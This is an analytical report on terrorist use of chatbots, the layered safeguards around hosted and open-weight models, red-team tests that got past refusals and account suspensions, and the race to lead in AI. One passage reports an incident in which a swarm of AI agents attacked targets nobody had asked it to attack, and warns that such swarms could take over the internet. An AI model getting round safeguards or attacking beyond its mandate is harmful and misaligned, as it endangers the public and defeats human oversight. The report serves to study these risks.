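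They also expect AI to help groups raise money through fake charities, forged documents and more convincing scams. Many groups need money more urgently than exotic weapons. Criminals already do all this, usually better than terrorists do.

Some jihadists are wary of AI. BISI's *ISIS’s Adoption of Generative AI Tools* describes a guide for Islamic State supporters that expressed deep concern about the data AI companies collect, which is a reasonable worry for anyone who uses a hosted chatbot.

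### Rapid adoption and gradual effects

Juelich's findings and the CSIS brief, published in the same month, seem to conflict. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that terrorists' use of AI had been "faster, more extensive, and more systematic than I thought". Subrahmanian and Byman expect its effects to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". In May 2026, another cautious article, *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, found limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves what terrorists can do.

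Subrahmanian and Byman disagree with Juelich about how armed groups behave. They describe most groups as conservative organisations, short of money and expertise, for which a failed experiment can be fatal. Juelich reports that Boko Haram put its commanders through courses and built teams around a technology that was barely two years old. Her evidence on this point is better because she asked people who were there, while Subrahmanian and Byman rely largely on how groups adopted earlier technologies. But her study covers one movement with foreign backing and an unusual record of innovation, so it doesn't show that they are wrong about most groups.

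Juelich thinks attention to catastrophic weapons has led people to overlook groups' use of AI to solve everyday problems, a middle ground between propaganda and mass destruction. The CSIS brief gives more space to propaganda and recruitment, though it also covers planning. Some of this difference comes from the evidence each had, since propaganda is public, unlike a commander's questions to a chatbot.

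These writers are much closer on the size of the effect. A chatbot is the kind of cheap, widely available product that Subrahmanian and Byman expect terrorists to adopt, but a group can adopt a tool quickly and thoroughly and still gain only a little from it in each attack. Juelich accepts that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional". AI has helped the group build better bombs, repair weapons and raid in smaller parties, all of which it did or could have done before. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* likewise treats AI as strengthening existing tactics.

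Small gains can still lead to many deaths when a group attacks often, as Subrahmanian and Byman recognise. Suppose that a group carries out 300 attacks a year, that each kills five people on average, and that AI makes each one 10 per cent deadlier. The last two numbers are invented, but on those assumptions 150 more people would die each year, even if none of the attacks looked new. Such an increase would be very hard to detect in a war where the number of deaths varies widely from year to year.

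Neither faction has acquired chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Some of Juelich's interviewees said their group had considered weapons of mass killing, and she takes this as a warning. Subrahmanian and Byman see a greater danger in cults and people who simply hate society, who have few or no supporters to protect. An AI unit makes it easy for a group to ask about such weapons, but the practical obstacles to making one remain.

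## Safeguards on hosted models and on open-weight models

Former Boko Haram members said that chatbots sometimes refused their requests, but that trained users got answers anyway. Refusals are one of several protections a company can put around a hosted model.

### The layers around a hosted model

| Layer | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Openly harmful requests | Requests that look harmless, and subjects the developer didn't train for |
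| Filters on questions and answers | Known dangerous material, even if the model would have supplied it | Planning that resembles ordinary work |
| Account monitoring and suspension | Suspicious patterns over many conversations | Brief use, and answers already given before anyone notices |
| Identity checks | Banned users who return, and people unwilling to give their names | People with no record, and stolen accounts |
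| Limited access | Nearly everyone the developer hasn't approved | Misuse by approved users, and anyone content with a weaker model |

ISWAP's question about how to jump a trench on a motorcycle shows why the first two layers have trouble with conventional attacks. A stunt rider might ask the same question, so a filter that blocked it would block him too. Questions about dangerous viruses are easier to filter because few people have a good reason to ask for the details.

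Developers combine the layers because none is reliable alone. James Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University in Beijing, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), describes the usual comparison with slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice will probably stop a threat that slips through a hole in another. If three layers each stopped nine dangerous requests in ten and failed independently, only one request in 1,000 would get through. The assumption of independence is optimistic, because a request that appears harmless will often get past both the model and a filter.

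Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. On the same invented numbers, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. If the company closed the account after 100 attempts, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Suspension can therefore help even when it comes too late to prevent a particular answer.

Many companies have published policies that tie safeguards to a model's abilities. They promise specific responses if tests show that a model has passed a certain threshold, such as restricting it to verified users. A higher threshold may mean no public release, which is how Anthropic handled Mythos Preview. James Zhang notes that it is unclear whether companies would keep these promises under pressure.

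Stricter safeguards also block legitimate questions. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Reflection AI reports that Beam, the open-weight model in its biology trial, refuses or deflects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests but complies with only 81.5 per cent of harmless ones.

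### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

In April 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for a study requested by Senator Maggie Hassan. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario involving a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to a scenario involving an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm. They tested each chatbot once.

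GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that all four produced a feasible plan in less than 12 hours, with specific targets, locations, times and methods. In every test, the investigators triggered safeguards, including refusals, deleted answers and suspended accounts, and overcame them. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, one of whom commanded a large city's bomb squad.

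None of the information was new, but GAO is concerned that the chatbots assembled it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. The 12-hour figure is better supported than the comparison with weeks or months, because the investigators did not test people planning without chatbots. RAND's earlier trial did, and found no reliable difference in viability between plans made with and without chatbots, but the chatbots it used were nearly three years older.

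Faster planning matters most when planning is a large part of the work. If half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort doubles, as Righetti estimated, cutting a month from a six-month project would let about a fifth more people finish, while cutting a month from a two-month project would let twice as many finish. Faster planning is therefore likely to help someone preparing a gun attack more than someone trying to grow a virus.

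Four successes in four tests is a small sample. If all the chatbots had the same underlying failure rate, the result would be consistent with a rate as low as 40 per cent. Even that rate would mean poor protection against anyone willing to try again. Skill may matter more than luck, since GAO says the time needed could vary with the user's experience. James Zhang argues that testers should specify the attacker, including the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A lone teenager might do worse than GAO's investigators, while a group with a dedicated AI team might match them.

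According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the four companies told GAO that they test their systems continually, use several layers of protection and have improved both models and safeguards since the spring. GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. For an older GAO report, developers said that they monitor how people use their models, and one said that it restricts users who break its rules. Only repeating the tests would show whether the latest improvements would have stopped the investigators. The public can't compare the companies because GAO did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan.

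Monitoring can help even when a plotter gets an answer, because the company may have a record of what he asked. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated that the cost of reliably defeating safeguards differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models. A plotter can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so if the most careful company improves its own, he may just use a competitor's model.

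### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, the group that tracks attacks involving AI, has tested far more models than GAO, but less thoroughly. *Guardrails Under Test*, by the group's director, Adam Hadley (2026), describes a pilot that graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, of which 23 were open-weight and four were hosted only. Third parties had removed the safeguards from two of the open-weight models.

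Each test was a single question in English, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal. The questions covered 26 of about 150 kinds of terrorist misuse the group has identified. To measure uplift, the group had an AI agent run equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded how much the model's answer added to that. It also considered accuracy, since a confident but wrong answer about a weapon gives no uplift.

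Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports that around a third of the models' answers gave usable help beyond what a search would easily find. The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of cases they began by refusing but then supplied the content, so counting refusals could make a model look safer than it is. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about explosives or about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond public sources, and nine of those models gave accurate, usable instructions.

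Models refused about 80 per cent of questions about explosives, but only about a third of questions about some other weapons. They complied with about two-thirds of requests for help with things like keeping an operation secret. How often they helped depended heavily on the user's stated purpose, which a chatbot can't check.

The two altered models complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests, which raised the average. If every model answered the same number of questions, leaving those two out would lower the share of helpful answers from about 33 per cent to about 28 per cent. Hadley calls the pilot's results lower bounds because real users can ask follow-up questions. The results are a reasonable lower bound on how much text a determined user could extract, but a less useful guide to how many attacks would succeed, because novices in the laboratory trials often failed even with advice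 from the best models.

A larger round of testing in October covered more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. Three in five of the models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100, or if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

This rule is strict, which makes sense when one answer could do great harm. If 100 of the questions were about mass-casualty subjects and a model wrongly answered an average of one in 200, it would have a 39 per cent chance of failing on those questions alone. The failure rate therefore shouldn't be read as the share of requests that models answer.

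In the pilot, Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral scored lowest, apart from the two altered models. Neither openness nor country of origin predicted how well the original safeguards worked. A policy that simply favoured models from democracies would have ranked Mistral's models above Falcon3 and MiniMax, even though Mistral's gave more help with terrorism in this test.

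Hadley also objects that official safety reviews don't treat terrorism separately. A US executive order of June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary pre-release review of models and a classified process for testing cyber abilities. The government's agreements with leading companies also cover biological and chemical weapons, but Hadley sees no plan to test how models respond to someone who wants help with terrorism more generally.

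An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) similarly urges companies to treat conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire experts in terrorism. It argues that this is in the companies' own interests, because a major AI-assisted attack could lead to hasty regulation that slowed American developers and benefited China. Both proposals fit the evidence, since the AI-assisted attacks known so far have used conventional weapons, but they would be hard to carry out without blocking many innocent questions.

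### What changes when anyone can download the weights

Trained refusals are the only layer in the table that comes with a downloaded model, and they are not dependable. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes tests of 21 leading open-weight models by a team led by the university and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. All 21 could be altered despite their safeguards. In Tech Against Terrorism's October tests, every model with its safeguards removed failed. One of Meta's smaller Llama models scored 97 out of 100 as released and about three after somebody altered it, according to Kitson (2026), in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*. Meta replied that it tests its systems rigorously and that its terms forbid illegal or malicious use, but such terms are unlikely to deter a terrorist.

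Removing safeguards can make a model less capable, and the result is less certain with the largest models. The largest models are also hard to run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for a home computer. Hadley calls this a problem of logistics rather than a safety feature, because somebody with enough hardware could run an altered copy and sell access to it. The model would then be hosted by a company with no interest in stopping misuse.

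Kimi K3's safeguards were weak even on the servers of its developer, Moonshot. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the hosted version on a simulated 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American systems. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write code that exploits software flaws. Moonshot published the weights four days after the assessment.

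Hadley thinks that a capable open-weight model without safeguards would be close to an ideal technology for terrorists. He agrees with sceptics that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, available and simple, but says that such a model is all three. It requires no account, and no company can record what the user asks it. This privacy might appeal to Islamic State supporters who worry about AI companies collecting their data.

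There is little evidence that terrorists have made this switch. Kitson reports that Tech Against Terrorism found no extremist organisation using altered models, apart from one extremist chatbot. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* mentions a person in a chat room for Islamic State supporters who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research an attack on a building in the United States. Such a boast is weak evidence, but private use is hard to detect. Boko Haram's teams seem to have been satisfied with ordinary chatbots. If companies make those harder to misuse, more groups will have a reason to look for alternatives.

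### Marginal risk and the accumulation of small steps

Defenders of open release usually argue from marginal risk. In its strongest form, the argument is that a release can be blamed only for harm that would not have happened without it. If an attacker can already download an equally useful model, withholding another one only deprives everyone else of its benefits. Without such a comparison, a government would have grounds to ban textbooks and search engines, which also provide dangerous information.

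GAO's findings give this argument some support. Its investigators got an attack plan from a hosted chatbot in less than 12 hours, so an open-weight model with the same abilities might add little risk. But the investigators repeatedly triggered safeguards, which the companies say they have since improved. With an open-weight model, nothing would have alerted the developer, and people could have kept using the flawed version indefinitely.

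Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested the model's practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. James Zhang reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's best hosted models. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well as gpt-oss, although OpenAI concluded in its report that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities.

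How much risk a release adds depends on what it is compared with, and developers have no agreed baseline. Suppose an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of success with the internet alone, 3 per cent with the best existing open-weight model and 3.2 per cent with a new one. The new model adds 0.2 percentage points compared with the existing model, but 1.2 points compared with the internet alone. If two developers plan similar releases in the same month, each can truthfully say that its own release will make almost no difference because the other model will be available anyway.

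Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can build up. A regulator could limit the total by fixing the baseline at a certain date and counting everything released since. But a later developer might then be refused permission to release its model mainly because of risk its competitors created, and exempting that developer would let the risk build up again.

The marginal test should also apply to benefits. If an almost identical model is already available, attackers gain little from another, and hospitals and researchers may gain little too. A developer can't fairly claim that its model is no more dangerous than existing ones and then count all the benefits of open models in its favour.

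Hadley makes a different point about small steps, arguing that a long conversation can also help a single would-be attacker by correcting a misunderstanding, refining the choice of target, easing a doubt or taking the project seriously. A test that scores one answer at a time would miss much of this help. People who say the information is on the internet anyway tend to imagine one decisive answer that turns a harmless person into a bomb maker. Chail's conversations with a chatbot before he went to Windsor make Hadley's idea plausible, but nobody has measured how large the effect is.

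### The case for open release

Many of those who warn about open-weight models also want them to exist. Sirisha Rambhatla, a professor who worked on the Waterloo study, calls them essential to research and accountability. Hadley says his article is not an argument against publishing weights, because open models cut organisations' costs and let countries run AI under their own laws. James Zhang adds that open release spreads power, which matters to anyone who fears that a few companies or governments will control AI. However, authoritarian states can use the same models.

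Another common argument is that openness helps defenders, because more people can look for flaws and study how to fix them. James Zhang doubts that this will be enough in computer security. An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to block them all, and defenders may be slow to trust unreliable AI tools in important systems. He cites an early poll of experts that suggested attackers might have the advantage, at least in the short term. The Firefox developers' success with a hosted model shows that defenders can benefit without open weights, although the model's developer then decides which defenders get help.

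The disagreement is therefore often about particular releases rather than openness in general. A small model that a hospital uses to sort records may bring most of the benefits of openness at little risk. The most capable models are harder to judge because the same capabilities make them useful to both researchers and attackers.

### Choices before a first major attack

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and work out why. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) uses this exercise to examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack. Juelich co-wrote the study, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October.

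The study ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about how the first major attack might happen. The predictions are falsifiable, which is an improvement on warnings so vague that any attack would seem to confirm them. But only an attack can test them, and by then it will be too late to prevent that attack. The study also excludes conventional shootings and bombings unless they involve cyber, biological or chemical means.

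Developers first decide whether to publish a model's weights. Hadley wants them to try removing their own safeguards before release and to publish the results. If the safeguards can be removed and the model is dangerous enough, he thinks it may be right to control the release or withhold the model. He knows of no major open-weight release that came with such a test. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, which James Zhang describes as an assessment of resistance to tampering, seems to come close.

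In September 2026 Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 listings on a single hosting site that promoted models without censorship or security measures. The group wants limits on the distribution of altered models, and Hadley wants companies that run models for others to check their large-scale customers. Neither measure would reach copies on private computers, but both could still make a difference for the largest models, which few people can run without renting hardware.

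Governments have said that restricting the release of the most capable open-weight models is one of the strongest safeguards. According to Zhang, however, they have no clear procedure for deciding when to restrict a release. Laws in California and the European Union require developers to disclose how they manage risks but mostly let them choose the technical measures.

Any such procedure would have to specify who bears the burden of proof. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If a government has to prove danger before it can block a release, it may learn of the danger only after thousands of people have the weights. Developers who have to prove safety may never be able to publish a frontier model.

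## The argument that democracies should lead in AI

People who argue that democracies should lead in AI worry mainly about what governments could do with it, and less about terrorism. They fear that an authoritarian state with the best models could defeat other countries in war or make its rule at home permanent.

### How the claim developed

Sam Altman made the best-known version of the argument in the Washington Post in July 2024. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, reports that he described two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies build AI and spread its benefits, and in the other, authoritarian governments use it to keep and extend their power. "There is no third option," Altman wrote. He proposed a US-led coalition that would protect its AI from theft, build far more data centres and power plants, agree rules on exports and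 foreign investment, and create institutions to set global norms.

Three months later, in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei set out a more forceful plan that he called an "entente" strategy. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply of chips, growing quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would then use AI to gain military superiority, while sharing AI's benefits with any country that supported it.

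Google adopted the claim in February 2025, when it revised its published principles and two senior executives wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". In the same revision, Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms. That June, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a US House committee that AI systems reflect the societies that build them. Another speaker at the hearing called the contest with China "a new Cold War" (U.S. Congress, 2025).

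Anthropic's May 2026 paper was the first of these statements to specify how large the lead should be. It describes two versions of 2028. In the better one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't match the new models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the worse one, Chinese models are only a few months behind and are spreading around the world because they are cheap.

The following month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described his proposed coalition in more detail. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would also defend one another, coordinate their safety rules, and refuse to use AI for repression.

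*Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman repeated his argument in July 2026. By then he and Amodei were drawing very different policies from it on who should be able to download advanced models. Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-source AI, and that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that neither signed nor supported it. Altman said that people who give up freedom for security come to regret it. In its own position on open-weight models, Anthropic opposes a general ban but calls for safety tests on all sufficiently capable models and for keeping powerful chips "out of authoritarian hands".

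### The premises

These statements leave some of their reasoning unstated. Written out in full, it has six premises:

1. AI will shift the balance of power between countries.
2. A country can turn a lead in AI into military and economic power.
3. Whoever leads will set the rules that others follow.
4. Democracies are more accountable than autocracies for how they use AI.
5. A lead gives the leader time to make AI safe.
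6. Democracies can keep the lead.

The argument depends on some of these claims more than others. A person who doubts that the leader will set global rules, or will use its lead time for safety work, could still want democracies ahead for military reasons. But the military argument fails if a lead in AI brings little power, or if the lead disappears before anyone can use it.

### From better models to more power

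Amodei asks readers to imagine AI as a country of 100 million geniuses in a data centre. Ten million could work on military strategy, ten million on making drones, ten million on weapons research, and so on. He says a nation even three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that democracies need strong AI and that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei asserts, without demonstrating, that a lead in AI would bring dominance. A country can lead in benchmark scores, robotics, cyber defence, factories or the use of AI in ordinary offices, and different countries may hold these leads. A lead in AI also doesn't remove the need to mine minerals, build drones and get them to the battlefield. Bauschard would ask whether any given lead works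 outside a benchmark, can defeat the other side's countermeasures, and will outlast the next model release.

Anthropic partly concedes this, saying in its paper that a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead if it adopted them faster and more widely. But it replies that AI could speed up research on chips, materials and weapons, so a lead in models would grow into a lead in those fields. It adds that some new abilities, such as hacking, need hardly any manufacturing. The company argues that if a Chinese developer had built Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

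Bauschard's objection is therefore strongest for drones and weakest for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the length of security tasks AI models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a country six months ahead would have models that could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as its rival's could. The ratio would be about six with a 12-month lead and about 34 with a 24-month lead. These figures make it plausible that a year's lead would matter in computer security, although they don't show that it would let one country dominate another.

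The comparison with swordsmen also assumes a gap of three years, which is longer than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. Amodei also compares AI with nuclear weapons, but their history gives his argument only limited support. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years after 1945, yet during that time the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. AI might turn out differently if, unlike a bomb, it can speed up its own development.

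A large lead could also provoke the attack it is supposed to deter. Bauschard cites a warning in a 2025 FP Analytics report that China might move against Taiwan or American interests if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. Anthropic expects the opposite, calling an overwhelming American advantage "a powerful deterrent to aggression". But Anthropic's paper describes the world after the lead is secure, when a country that is far behind has good reason not to fight. It barely discusses how China would behave before then, when a country that expects to be far behind in two years may decide to act.

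### Who sets the rules, and for whom

Anthropic argues that the political systems in which companies build the most advanced AI will shape the rules and norms for its use. It also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. It says only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety results by 2025, and cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

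Politics may not be the cause of that large difference, since a model's country of origin didn't predict how well its safeguards worked in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot. A company's priorities seem to matter at least as much as its country's system of government.

The leading country also needs other countries to use its technology if it is to set the rules. In Anthropic's worse scenario, China gains influence over poorer markets with second-rate but cheap models that run on older chips. If that can happen, having the most capable model doesn't guarantee that a country's norms will spread. Anthropic therefore wants the US government to promote exports of American AI as well as restrict sales to China.

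Most countries would have no part in writing these rules. In Anthropic's better scenario, all the leading developers are American, so a "democratic lead" would leave Japan, Brazil and Kenya dependent on companies they don't regulate and a government their citizens can't vote out. Amodei says members of his coalition would keep full authority over their own affairs and share in the benefits, for example through faster approval of new medicines. Countries that are not natural allies could join by meeting the coalition's standards, and he would like the whole world to join eventually. He also wants to make clear the disadvantages of staying outside.

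An invitation to join is better than permanent exclusion, but a country that must choose between accepting the founders' terms and losing access to advanced chips has little bargaining power. The plan would be easier to defend as democratic if latecomers had a vote on the standards.

### Accountability at home

Autocrats have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and those people sometimes refuse. Anthropic fears that AI could remove this limit. A government would need far fewer loyal officials if it could use AI to watch everyone and enforce its orders.

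The same danger exists in democracies. Amodei warns that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers might object to. He suggests giving a court or legal review panel an off switch, banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, and stopping the government from buying bulk personal data that it could analyse with AI. He also suggests that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as good as the government's.

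With these proposals, Amodei's premise becomes that democracies can be trusted with powerful AI if they strengthen their checks on government power. This is a weaker and more believable claim than saying they can be trusted already. The argument only requires democracies to be more accountable than the Chinese government, and they plainly are, although the recent weakening of Congress shows that their checks may not last.

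A bigger lead also makes those checks more important, because an advantage large enough to overpower China could overpower allies too, and perhaps the leading country's own citizens. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that after authoritarian governments, "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". In his June essay, he argues that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and that each needs checks on its power. A policy aimed only at maximizing the lead would not create those checks.

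### A model of the race

The claim that a lead gives time for safety can be examined with a little mathematics. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the precipice*, a model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. It uses four ideas:

- Capability is how good a team is at building AI. The gap between the two best teams, written Δ, is the lead.
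- Safety, written *s*, runs from 0 to 1. It is the chance that a team's AI will not cause a disaster, so a team with *s* = 0.8 takes a 20 per cent risk.
- Enmity, written *e*, also runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a team minds losing. Winning safely is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.
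- The winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety, because precautions slow a team down.

Suppose that there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by taking more risk, with a safety level just below *s* − Δ. That is also roughly what winning would be worth to it. Losing to the leader is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

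(1 − *e*) × *s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ / *e*, or 1 if that is smaller. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither team could do better by changing its own choice alone.

If the leader has a narrow lead of 0.1 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If it chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would then be worth about 0.4 to the follower and losing only 0.25, so the follower would choose that level and win. With a wide lead of 0.4 and the same enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent.

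| Situation | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow lead | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Wide lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Lead doubled, but enmity doubled too | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Narrow lead between teams that hardly mind losing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0% |

The wide-lead case supports Anthropic's argument that a close race makes companies and governments less careful. But that argument leaves out the effect of enmity between rivals, which the last two rows of the table show. Safety depends on the lead divided by the enmity, so a country that doubles its lead in ways that also double its rival's enmity is no safer. Reducing enmity can do as much good as pulling ahead. Export controls and talk of military dominance could plausibly increase enmity, though nobody knows by how much.

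These are also the best results the rules allow. If the leader expected the follower to abandon every precaution, it could stay ahead only with a safety level no higher than its lead, which is 0.1 in the narrow case and 0.4 in the wide one.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that having more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, they found that information about the teams' positions also increases it. A team that knows it is slightly behind knows that a small cut in safety could win the race, but it might hold back if it had to guess its position.

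The model simplifies by treating capability as fixed before the race starts, so gaining a lead has no downside. In reality, a country usually gains a lead by going faster, which may lead to dangerous systems sooner. Amodei (2026) acknowledges this about his own company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that a leading company has more influence over others' safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

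The race in the model also ends when somebody wins, whereas Anthropic expects a continuing contest with no finish line. In such a contest, a leader that used some of its lead to be cautious this year would have a smaller lead next year.

The teams in the model can also be companies, and a longer lead over China does nothing about the race between American companies. Amodei accepts that companies in democracies would have to coordinate their pace and would need the government's help to do some of this legally.

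### Slowing down without losing the lead

In January 2026 Amodei thought that slowing AI development was essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. By September he had changed his mind, and Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

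His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and a limit on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Puel notes that no AI developer had promised to act alone before, but calls the measures modest.

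According to Bauschard's summary of the essay, Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down and still stay ahead only if the delay is no longer than their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they delayed longer, he thinks China would take the risks that American companies were avoiding and, if it escaped disaster, could "militarily dominate democracies".

Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead and halve their rate of progress, while Chinese companies continue at full speed. After two years, the Americans have made one year's progress and the Chinese have caught up. The Americans could slow down less and for longer, but the total delay could not exceed 12 months without the Chinese pulling ahead. Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In May, Anthropic estimated that the American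 lead was "at least several months", which is probably too short to allow the extra time he wants. This is why he combines pacing with tighter export controls and talks with China. The controls are meant to lengthen the lead, and an agreement would reduce how much of a lead is needed.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to draw on. If Chinese progress fell to three-quarters of its usual speed when American progress was halved, a 12-month American lead would last four years rather than two. These figures are invented, but the argument is good if Anthropic is right that Chinese developers rely heavily on copying American models. Anthropic can't easily claim both that China keeps up by imitating those models and that China would race ahead if they stopped improving.

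Some critics think any slowdown is a mistake. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump in treating AI as a contest the United States has to win. Amodei's limit on the delay is meant to answer this objection, but it depends on knowing the size of the lead. If American officials thought the lead was 12 months when it was six, they could lose it while believing they were being careful. Officials afraid of that mistake would probably slow down less than the plan allows.

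Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that ten times as much compute gives a lead of about one to two years. That is roughly the lead Anthropic wants, so an American advantage in chips might leave room for safety rules. Anthropic expects such an advantage to grow, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and use better AI to build the next generation.

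Democracies' lead may still be temporary, especially if chips and model abilities keep leaking to China. Amodei's 2024 plan allowed for this. But a temporary lead only helps if democracies use it to achieve something lasting, such as making AI reliably safe or agreeing on rules while their bargaining position is strong.

There isn't much evidence yet that leaders will use their time this way. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI and another leading company had endorsed the idea of coordinated pacing, but neither had begun a formal pause. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow down through international agreement. Their request suggests that they didn't expect their employers to slow down unilaterally.

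In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A month later he said he would support a pause if it was part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). The two statements are compatible if he doubts that such a freeze is possible. He still opposes the United States stopping alone.

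### A race that nobody wins

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, attacked the entente plan in his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that competition to build AI more capable than humans is a suicide race rather than an arms race. The winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but if nobody knows how to control such an AI, both sides lose as soon as either builds it. He thought governments that understood this would restrain their own companies out of self-interest, and that countries could still compete over narrower AI tools that people can control.

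Tegmark's argument contradicts the race model's assumption that a team can make its AI safe by going slowly enough. Suppose even the most careful team in the world could reach a safety level of only 0.3. A wider lead would help up to that point, but the chance of disaster would never fall below 70 per cent, however far ahead the leader was.

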